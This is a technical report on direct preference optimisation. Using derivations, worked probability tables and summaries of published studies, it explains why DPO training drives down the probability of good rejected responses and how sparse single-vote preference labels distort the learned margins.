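# How direct preference optimisation lowers the probability of good rejected responses

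## Preference pairs, rewards and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the model's probability of writing the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

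A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution the model's policy. DPO usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy, is the baseline for measuring how training changes the probability of each response.

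The labels "chosen" and "rejected" are relative: a rejected response lost one comparison with one other response. The label doesn't show whether the response is poor or could be an answer that most people would be glad to get. In this report, a model has "unlearned" a good response if training lowers the probability of that response further than its quality warrants. Elsewhere in machine learning, "unlearning" means deliberately removing knowledge from a model.

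### Where the pairs come from

In the scheme Rafailov and colleagues describe, the supervised model writes two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Several public collections of human comparisons are large. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 169,352 pairs in HH-RLHF, a general-purpose set, and 193,841 in a set of comparisons between summaries. But human labels are expensive, and many newer datasets rely on a judge model instead. The judge may be an ordinary language model instructed to grade or compare responses, or a reward model trained to output a number for the quality of a response.

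UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a variety of models. GPT-4 scored every response on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. DPO needs pairs, so according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the binarised version takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from the other three. Ignoring ties, the rejected response is the second-highest-scoring one a third of the time.

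The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA combined several methods of building preference pairs. For prompts with a checkable answer, NVIDIA used a correct response as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. For other prompts, a language model compared the two responses twice, with their order swapped, and NVIDIA kept the pair only if both comparisons favoured the same response. In later rounds, a reward model replaced the language model as judge. For some pairs, NVIDIA sampled its best model at the time repeatedly, to make the comparisons deliberately hard.

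More recent recipes tend instead to widen the gap in quality between the two responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models from Switzerland, used responses from 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A judge scored each response from one to five on four qualities, and the best and worst responses formed the pair. The reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used pairs made without a judge. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. Both papers cite the hypothesis that the gain from training depends more on the difference in quality within a pair than on the quality of either response.

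### Rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

The theory behind DPO assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for its quality. Nobody observes the reward directly. What people reveal is preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model connects the two:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The left side is the true preference probability, the share of all relevant raters who would prefer y₁ to y₂. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.4 about 60%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 4 about 98%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change it.

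This is a strong assumption about people. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that if 60% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then under the model about 77.8% must prefer A to C, but the share among real raters could be different.

### Deriving the loss

RLHF and DPO share an objective. For each prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

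Here π₀ is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

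log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution q:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL term matters, and it is never negative and reaches zero only when π and q are identical. The best policy is therefore q, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x).

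This optimum also shows how far the probability of a slightly worse response should fall relative to that of a better one. It multiplies the reference policy's ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by exp(reward gap/β), which under Bradley–Terry is the odds of preference raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of raters prefer one response to the other, the odds are 1.5. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. With β at 0.1, their default, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. At a low β, even a perfect optimiser would therefore make the slightly worse response much rarer relative to the better one. Unlearning here means a fall larger than the optimum implies.

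To get from the optimum to a training method, solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation to estimate in practice. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, where the Z(x) term cancels. Each reward then reduces to β log[q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which involves only the probabilities of two language models. Dropping Z(x) also loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form with exactly one policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

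The last step puts the policy under training, π, in the place of the unknown q, and asks which π makes the recorded labels most likely. Write w for the chosen response (the winner) and l for the rejected one (the loser). The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

The two terms inside the brackets are implicit rewards, and their difference is the margin. Training increases the margin, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

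The true reward r does not appear in the final loss, which contains only the probabilities of two responses under two models, the setting β and the record of which response won. A pair that a judge scored 9 and 8 therefore enters the loss in the same form as a pair scored 9 and 1. A typical dataset records one verdict per pair, so it does not show the size of the gap. If many raters voted on every pair, omitting the scores would do no harm, because the frequency of wins would reflect the size of the gap. With 60 votes against 40, for example, the loss is lowest where σ(margin) equals 0.6.

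### Three ways for a rejected response to be good

The table shows four responses to the prompt "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" The rewards are invented, and the last column is calculated from them with the Bradley–Terry formula. Response D is typical of the reference policy's output.

| Response | Advice | Reward | Raters who prefer it to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Blot, rinse in cold water, soak in dish soap and hydrogen peroxide; test a hidden seam first, since peroxide can bleach dyes; keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain has gone | 4.4 | 99% |
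| B | Blot, rinse in cold water, soak for half an hour in dish soap and hydrogen peroxide, then wash | 2.4 | 92% |
| C | Blot, rinse in cold water, soak overnight in oxygen bleach, then wash | 2.0 | 88% |
| D | Use a good stain remover and wash it as soon as you can | 0 | 50% |

Suppose a rater compares responses B and C and picks B. C goes into the data as rejected, although 40% of raters would have picked it and it is nearly as good as B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* that preference data often contain such pairs, and give the example of responses scored 9 and 8 out of 10. But a rejected response that is nearly as good as the chosen one is not necessarily good, because both may be useless.

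C is worth keeping because it compares well with the answers a user would otherwise get. The usual measure of this is the win rate, the average probability that a response is preferred to responses from a stated source, which here is the reference policy. Zhang and Ranganath define win rate for whole models by averaging over prompts, the model's responses and the competitor's responses. They also prove that any evaluation consistent with people's preferences and with how often a model writes each response is a form of win rate. DPO does not optimise win rate directly, and improving the DPO loss does not necessarily improve the win rate.

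When C is paired with A, the reward gap is 2.4, so about 92% of raters choose A, and the label is correct. C is still a widely preferred response, because it has a high win rate against ordinary alternatives. The optimal policy q would lower C's probability relative to A and raise it relative to D, but the recorded pair contains only the comparison with A.

Suppose another rater compares B with C and is one of the 40% who prefer C. The data then show C as chosen and B as rejected, though most people prefer B. The label correctly records this rater's preference but is wrong about raters in general, so any fall in B's probability relative to C's is in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues warn that such reversals are quite possible in a finite dataset and more of a problem when an imperfect judge model supplies the labels. Reversals are more common when the two responses are nearly tied.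 If one randomly drawn rater decides, the label contradicts the majority 40% of the time at a reward gap of 0.4, but only 12% of the time at a gap of 2.

### How common such pairs are

One way to estimate how many labels are doubtful is to check them with an independent reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five open DPO datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model led to similar conclusions. Reward models make mistakes too, so the other 20–30% of labels aren't necessarily wrong, and agreement among human raters could be higher or lower. Djuhera and colleagues suspect that some of the choices were arbitrary or between near-identical responses. The fifth dataset, which is all code, was more consistent,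 perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

Judges are least accurate when the two responses are hard to tell apart. On a benchmark category of such pairs, NVIDIA's language model judge picked the right response 54% of the time, barely above chance, while its reward model did so 87% of the time.

The score gap between chosen and rejected responses depends heavily on how a team builds its pairs. In HelpSteer, which has human ratings, Djuhera and colleagues found score differences centred close to zero, so most of its pairs join responses of similar quality. UltraFeedback's differences spread more widely. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applied UltraFeedback's pairing rule to responses from a newer pool of models. Chosen responses averaged 4.747 and rejected ones 3.810. The Apertus developers reused that study's grading prompts with a scale from one to five. On such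 a scale, the average rejected response under this rule is fairly good, if the judge is right.

For the fixed dataset of Apertus 1.5, the developers chose their 24 models so that the responses would span a wide range of quality, then paired the top-scoring response with the bottom-scoring one. Good rejected responses should be rarer in such a dataset than under UltraFeedback's rule, though the developers' aim was a stronger training signal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* argues that a rejected response that is too strong leaves the model little to learn from.

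It is also incomplete. Pairing a large model with a small one, as the Olmo developers did, guarantees a quality gap only on average. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that small models fail often but occasionally write a high-scoring response. The Olmo team did not filter the rejected responses, so a good answer from the small model to an easy prompt can enter the data as one. A later stage of Apertus 1.5's training paired the best and worst of eight or twelve samples from the model itself. These samples probably resemble one another more than responses from 24 very different models do, so the worst of them is more likely to be decent.

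### The first description of the problem

Zhang and colleagues credit the observation to NVIDIA's June 2024 Nemotron-4 report. NVIDIA's engineers noticed that some rejected responses in their data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were much worse. They wrote that DPO enlarges the margin regardless, which leads to overfitting and to needless "unlearning" of high-quality rejected responses. The passage is short and mainly introduces a different loss, which fits the margin to the reward gap. It does not measure how far the probability of the good rejected responses fell.

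Despite this problem, NVIDIA used DPO to train Nemotron-4. It used 160,000 preference pairs and added a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. It then trained the model for three rounds with the new loss on 300,000 pairs.

### Who still uses DPO

Open models released in 2025 and 2026 still use DPO. The Olmo 3 developers applied it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with 200,000 prompts for the reasoning model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another Olmo 3 preference set, which combines 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations. *Jais 2* (2026) applied DPO to an Arabic-centred model, using more than 200,000 pairs judged by a leading language model. The Japanese LLM-jp project applied DPO directly after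 supervised fine-tuning, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

The Apertus 1.5 developers applied DPO late in training, after reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used only online DPO, in which the model generates new responses for every batch and a judge picks the pair. Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so they first trained that model on 245,898 fixed pairs. They released the larger model as it stood at the end of DPO.

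Reasoning models are a partial exception. The Olmo 3 report notes that most recent efforts to build them left out preference tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, also says that teams often skip it where a program can check the answer, because it is better at shaping taste than correctness. The Olmo developers disagree about correctness. They used DPO to improve their reasoning model's abilities after further imitation of a stronger model's reasoning had begun to make it worse.

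## How a single comparison lowers a good response

The needless unlearning that NVIDIA's engineers described starts with the gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. For one pair, a step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that raises a quantity fastest. The term ∇ log π(w|x) therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and −∇ log π(l|x) lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. Both terms have the same multiplier, so DPO gives equal weight to raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one.

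The multiplier is the product of β, which is constant, and the weight σ(−margin), which changes during training. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the weight as measuring how wrongly the implicit rewards order the pair. If the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward, the weight is close to 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. As the margin grows, the weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.000045 at 10, which makes the updates smaller. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

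But the weight never reaches zero. A larger margin always gives a lower loss, so a single label sets no limit on how far apart the two responses' probabilities should move.

The rewards don't affect the weight either. The right margin equals the reward gap, which is 1 if a response with reward 9 beat one with reward 8, and 8 if it beat one with reward 1, but DPO pushes the margin past both values. If the same pair were voted on repeatedly, the pushes from opposing votes would cancel at the right margin, and it would stop growing there. A single label has no opposing vote to cancel its push, so the margin keeps growing.

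An infinite margin would take infinitely long to reach, though. If a model could adjust every response independently, reaching a margin of 10 in small steps would take about 145 times as long as reaching a margin of 5. Real training runs stop long before the limit, so it shows the direction of training rather than where a typical run ends.

### Four responses and one label

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with rewards of 9, 8, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and β is 1. The policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A response's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the response with reward 9 beat the one with reward 8.

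Each training step raises the logit of the 9 and lowers the logit of the 8 by the same amount, so at a margin of 10 each has moved by 5. The logits of the 3 and the 1 do not change, and their probabilities change only because the four probabilities must add up to one. The last row of the table shows the reward optimum, the best policy for the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

| Policy (β = 1) | Reward 9 | Reward 8 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 |
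| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO at margin 1 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| DPO at margin 4 | 0.834 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| DPO at margin 10 | 0.991 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Reward optimum | 0.730 | 0.269 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |

The response with reward 8 starts one and a half times as likely as the response with reward 3. At a margin of 10, it is only about 1/99 as likely, but at the reward optimum it would be about 220 times as likely. The policy has learned to avoid the second-best answer far more strongly than two bad ones.

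DPO ignores the size of the reward gap, which explains most of the fall in the 8's probability but not all of it. At a margin of 1, the ratio between the probabilities of the 9 and the 8 is exactly right, but the 8 is already slightly less probable than the 3 and the 1 because the data don't compare it with either of them. Its further fall, from 0.169 to 0.000045, comes from a margin larger than the reward gap justifies.

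Zhang and colleagues point out that if the 9 and the 8 were the only responses, the policy that best fits the single label would always write the 9 and never the 8. They also describe the opposite problem. If a 9 beats a 0 in one comparison and a 1 beats a 0 in another, both winners count as chosen, and the labels don't favour the 9 over the 1.

### When a near-zero probability is a failure

When β is 0.1 instead of 1, the reward optimum gives the response with reward 9 a probability of 0.99995 and the response with reward 8 a probability of 0.000045. DPO gives the second response the same probability at a margin of 10 in the table, so a near-zero probability for a good response is not in itself a failure.

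At a β of 0.1, the reward optimum gives the 3 a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁷, so the 8 is still vastly more likely. DPO instead makes the 3 more likely than the 8.

The split between the two causes also changes at this β. A margin of 1 corresponds to a change of 10 in the logarithm of the ratio between the 9 and the 8, which produces the table's row for a margin of 10. The margin matches the reward gap, and the 8 has the probability it should have. The 3 and the 1 are too probable, at 0.0045 each when they should have almost nothing. If training continues to a margin of 2, the 8 falls further, to about two in a billion, which is unlearning in the strict sense.

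Average reward does not reliably show whether unlearning has happened. With β set back to 1, the DPO policy at a margin of 10 has an average reward of 8.94, higher than the reward optimum's 8.72, because it gives the best answer almost every time. It scores worse, at 7.79 against 8.11, only after subtracting the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In this example, unlearning does no harm to anyone who wants only the single best answer and has a label that identifies it correctly.

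### A measurement on a real model

Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect in the open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and another with DPO on relabelled data, which teach the model to write responses of a requested score. For the original model and each trained copy, they averaged the log-probabilities of the rejected responses in UltraFeedback's test set that had scored at least 5 out of 10. Ordinary DPO lowered the average substantially, while DPO on the relabelled data lowered it only slightly.

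The test pairs were not in the training data, so the fall carried over to new prompts. That could not happen in the four-response example, because each logit there is independent of the others.

This is direct evidence that DPO makes well-scored rejected responses less probable, but weaker evidence that their probability falls further than the rewards justify. The reward optimum raises a response's probability only if its reward is above β log Z(x), a kind of average of the rewards of the reference policy's responses that gives more weight to high rewards. In the four-response example this threshold is 8.11, so even the optimum slightly lowers the probability of the response with reward 8, from 0.30 to 0.269. Qwen2-7B-Instruct may well write answers that GPT-4 would score above 5. If so, the optimum would also lower the probability of a response that scored 5.

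Zhang and colleagues do not report the same averages for chosen responses, or for rejected responses that scored below 5. If the log-probability of those responses fell just as far, DPO may have made UltraFeedback's responses less probable in general. Many of them came from other models, whose styles Qwen2 might drop for reasons unrelated to quality. A better test would compare the change in log-probability across the whole range of scores, and check whether rejected responses scored 8 lose as much as those scored 3.

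### Why the rejected response absorbs most of the change

DPO gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The rejected response's log-probability can change more because it has no lower limit, while the preferred response's probability cannot rise above one. In the four-response example, at a margin of 10, the log-probability of the response scored 9 has risen by 1.2 and that of the response scored 8 has fallen by 8.8.

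In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) map the loss for every combination of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities. Their reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would add only 0.92 to the difference between the two log-probabilities. Each halving of the rejected response's probability adds 0.69, and it can be halved indefinitely. The loss can therefore approach its minimum at almost any probability of the chosen response, as long as the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

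*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability by a factor of π(w|x) / π(l|x), which is about 22,000 in the four-response example at a margin of 10. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability onto responses that are not in the data.

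The figure overstates the imbalance because a language model computes logits rather than adjusting probabilities directly, and a small change in the logit of a very improbable response barely changes its probability. Measured on the logits, the pushes on the 9 and the 8 are equal and opposite at every margin, and both fade as the weight shrinks. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues work through the gradients for single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds a response, and similarly find that the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are on the same scale. They maintain that the problem returns once the probabilities of many tokens are multiplied to give the probability of a whole response. Even so, the ceiling on probabilities explains the dominance better than an exploding gradient does.

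The ceiling should matter less for real text. A response of several hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability, so the chosen response's probability has plenty of room to rise, but in practice it often doesn't. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, far more than usual, to make the dynamics easy to see. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, with a steeper fall for the rejected ones. Yan and colleagues saw a related pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then lost probability to responses outside the data.

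In the four-response example, the probability of the chosen response, the 9, can only rise. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability, therefore requires something outside the loss for one pair, such as parameters that several responses share.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether it matters how fast the log-probability of rejected responses falls, using mathematics problems and two Baichuan2 models. It fell most slowly when both responses in each pair came from Baichuan2, and the share of fully correct solutions from the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. When both responses came from elsewhere, the share dropped to 26.8%. The 33-billion-parameter model fits this pattern less well, because it improved from 44.5% to 47.5% on its own responses but also to 46.6% on pairs from elsewhere. These results are weak evidence about good rejected responses,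 because the rejected solutions were either the worst of eight attempts, as judged by GPT-4, or written by a weaker model.

Cho and colleagues propose a remedy called Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's probability and the reference policy's. With equal parts of each, driving the rejected response's probability to zero can add at most 0.69 to the difference in log-probabilities, and any further increase has to come from the chosen response. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions for a model to follow, Bounded DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with the half-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

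Bounded DPO does not protect good rejected responses. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, its optimum gives the chosen response a probability of one and the rejected response a probability of zero. Their bound ignores rewards, so it treats a rejected response with a reward of 8 the same as one with a reward of 1.

### Whether DPO needs a good reference policy

So far the reward optimum has served as the yardstick for DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the reference policy is good enough. Their condition, which must hold for every pair in the data, is

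log[π₀(w|x) / π₀(l|x)] > −(reward gap)/β

At the reward optimum, the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one equals the reference policy's log-ratio plus (reward gap)/β. The condition is that this sum is positive, which means the optimal policy writes the chosen response more often than the rejected one. The condition fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough.

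A small change to the four-response example makes it fail. If the reference policy gives the 9 a probability of 0.05 and the 8 a probability of 0.55, the 8 is eleven times as likely as the 9. With β at 1, the reward optimum reduces that ratio to about four, so even a perfect optimiser leaves the 8 more likely than the 9.

The derivation of DPO seems to hold even when the optimal policy still gives the better response less probability than the worse one, although Yang and colleagues say it silently assumes this cannot happen. The log-ratio between the response with reward 9 and the one with reward 8 is −2.4 under the reference policy and −1.4 at the optimum. The increase of 1 equals the reward gap, and its sigmoid gives the correct preference probability of 73%. The derivation uses only this change, so the final log-ratio doesn't have to be positive. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues that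 any reward function fits their formula requires only that the reference policy gives every response some probability.

Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the central substitution in the derivation holds "regardless of the sign", but say the assumption still matters because RLHF and DPO have different optima without it. To prove this, they start at the RLHF optimum for a pair that violates the assumption, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and show that this lowers the DPO loss.

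That is true, but the same shift also lowers the loss for a pair that meets the condition, because with only one label a larger margin always gives a lower loss. The proof therefore shows that the margin has no limit, regardless of the quality of the reference policy. If many raters voted on the pair, the DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of 1 under both the good and the bad reference policy. Whether DPO matches RLHF on a pair therefore depends on the labels. The condition of Yang and colleagues determines only which of the two responses the optimal policy writes more often.

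This ranking may still matter to someone training a model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β at 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in an UltraFeedback-based dataset violated the condition. The average value of (reward gap)/β was 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69. The 45.5% therefore mostly reflects how often the reference policy gave the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. With long texts, that can happen simply because the chosen response is longer.

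On such a pair, DPO can lower its loss while the policy continues to favour the rejected response. If the reference log-ratio is −46.69, the policy starts to favour the chosen response only when the margin reaches 4.7, and by then the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.009. Yang and colleagues regard this slowdown as a trap. But when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, stopping early leaves the policy closer to the reward optimum than continuing would. For a reward gap of 1, the optimal log-ratio is −36.69, only 10 above the reference.

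Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20–40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. In AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the length-adjusted win rate was 15–17%. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 24–28% from the same reference policies. A bad reference policy evidently hurts DPO, but the experiment cannot show that it hurts DPO more than RLHF, because they did not run RLHF from the damaged policies. RLHF also penalises movement away from the reference policy, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its optimum also favours the rejected response when their condition fails.

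CPO subtracts an extra amount from the margin inside the loss, which keeps the weight high for longer and helps the chosen response overtake the rejected one. The amount depends on the reference probabilities, not on the rewards. It is 1.67 in the original four-response example, using the setting from the CPO paper's main experiments. At a margin of 1, where the push should stop given the gap between the 9 and the 8, the weight is then 0.66 instead of DPO's 0.27, so CPO pushes the 8 down more than twice as hard.

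## What a limited sample of comparisons gets wrong

If many raters voted on every pair of responses, DPO's margins would settle at the true reward gaps. But most datasets record one vote per pair and compare each response with only one or two others. A single vote can be wrong, and even a correct vote doesn't show how much better the preferred response was. More votes on the same pair would fix this, but a good response that was compared only with a better one would still need to be compared with others.

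### One vote per pair

In the four-response example, with rewards of 9, 8, 3 and 1 and β at 1, 73% of raters prefer the response with reward 9 to the one with reward 8. A single rater therefore picks the worse response 27% of the time. A majority vote among three raters picks it about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among five about 12%.

*ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with unreliable preferences, reports that many studies have found 20–40% of labels to be incorrect or ambiguous, whether they came from people or language models. This can happen even when raters are careful, because honest votes on nearly tied responses often contradict the majority.

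A correct vote also distorts the fitted margin, because one vote out of one is 100%, which only an infinite margin can match. With three votes, the best-fitting margin is infinite if the raters all agree and log 2, or 0.69, if they split two to one. At a reward gap of 1, they all agree 41% of the time, and neither outcome gives the right margin. With 100 votes at the same gap, the fitted margin is within about 0.45 of the right value 95% of the time.

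*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the objective that DPO shares with RLHF. If every rater prefers one response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between the two. The optimal policy then gives the other response zero probability, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A small sample of raters can be unanimous by chance even when raters as a whole are not. If 80% of raters prefer a response, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time.

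This happens because DPO converts preference probabilities into log-odds. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 98.2% to 99.3%. But a nearly unanimous preference doesn't imply a large difference in quality. Nearly everyone would prefer a good answer to a copy of it with one spelling mistake, though the copy might still be better than most other answers.

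Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has less of this problem in practice because its separate reward model tends to underfit the comparisons, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that the DPO loss constrains the policy very little when preference labels are this sparse. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. At every minimum of the loss, the chosen response is then infinitely more likely than the rejected one, and β affects only how fast training approaches that limit. They argue that real training is close to this case, since datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters.

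The loss is at its minimum whenever every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen response has a probability above zero. In the four-response example, a policy reaches this minimum if it gives the 1 a probability of 99.9%, the 9 a probability of 0.1% and the 8 a probability of zero. Training with separate logits wouldn't end there, because it can only raise the probability of the 9. The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but training may reach only some of them.

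Fisch and colleagues also analyse a simple model that does move in such a direction. It picks each word independently of the others. Suppose it knows four words and writes three-word answers, and it is trained on one comparison, in which "blot rinse soak" is preferred to "blot rinse scrub". Training makes "soak" more likely and "scrub" less likely in every position. When the margin reaches 6, with β at 1, the probability of the chosen answer has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "soak soak soak" has risen to 75%. Fisch and colleagues show that the chosen response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar, as they often are when the rejected response is good. A real language model takes account of word order, so it need not fail this way.

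### Responses that meet the wrong opponents

Unlimited votes between the 9 and the 8 would give the correct margin of 1, but the 8 would still end up less probable than the 3. More than 99% of raters would prefer the 8 to the 3, but no one has asked them to compare the two. The table shows what changes when raters also vote on other pairs.

| Pairs with unlimited votes | Reward 9 | Reward 8 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 |
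| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference policy) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 against 8 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 9 against 8, and 8 against 3 | 0.697 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| All six pairs | 0.730 | 0.269 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |

Comparing the response with reward 8 against one more response brings its probability almost to the correct level. With all six pairs, DPO has the same optimum as the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three pairs are enough if they link all four responses, because the reward gap between any two responses is the sum of the gaps between the pairs that link them.

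Comparisons with a weak response show that a response is good, but little about how it ranks among other good ones. In 1,000 votes against a response scored 3, a response scored 9 would lose two or three, and one scored 8 would lose about seven. Telling the 9 from the 8 this way would take far more votes than comparing them directly.

A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of error. A training step raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy, and lowers it if the true chance is smaller. Both chances are averages over the opponents the response meets in the data. The implied chance of beating one opponent is the sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and it starts at 50% for every pair.

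If the response scored 8 is compared only with the one scored 9, its true chance of winning is 27%, so training lowers its probability until the policy also implies a 27% chance of winning. If half its comparisons are with the response scored 3 instead, its average chance of winning is 63%, and its probability rises at first.

The same theorem holds for a finite dataset, with the share of recorded wins in place of the true chance of winning. A response that appears once and loses has a share of zero. The model's implied chance that it wins is always above zero, so every further training step on that pair lowers the response's probability.

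The rule for choosing pairs is therefore important. UltraFeedback's binarised version always marks the best of four responses as chosen, so the second-best can enter the data only as a rejected response. If the dataset included all six pairs, the second-best would win two of its three comparisons, and DPO would initially raise its probability. Pairing the best response with the worst keeps the second-best out of the data, which at least avoids pushing its probability down directly.

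The theorem assumes that each response's probability can change independently, ignoring the requirement that probabilities add up to one. It therefore predicts no change for the 3 and the 1 when they are missing from the data, though normalisation lowers both from 0.20 to 0.186. Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair changed a language model's probabilities as predicted, but also made a response similar to the chosen one more likely.

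They also prove that the loss does not determine the total probability of the compared responses. Halving the probabilities of the responses scored 9 and 8, and moving the freed probability to those scored 3 and 1, would not change the loss. They recommend including more high-quality responses in the data and collecting new pairs from the model as it improves.

### What more votes can and cannot fix

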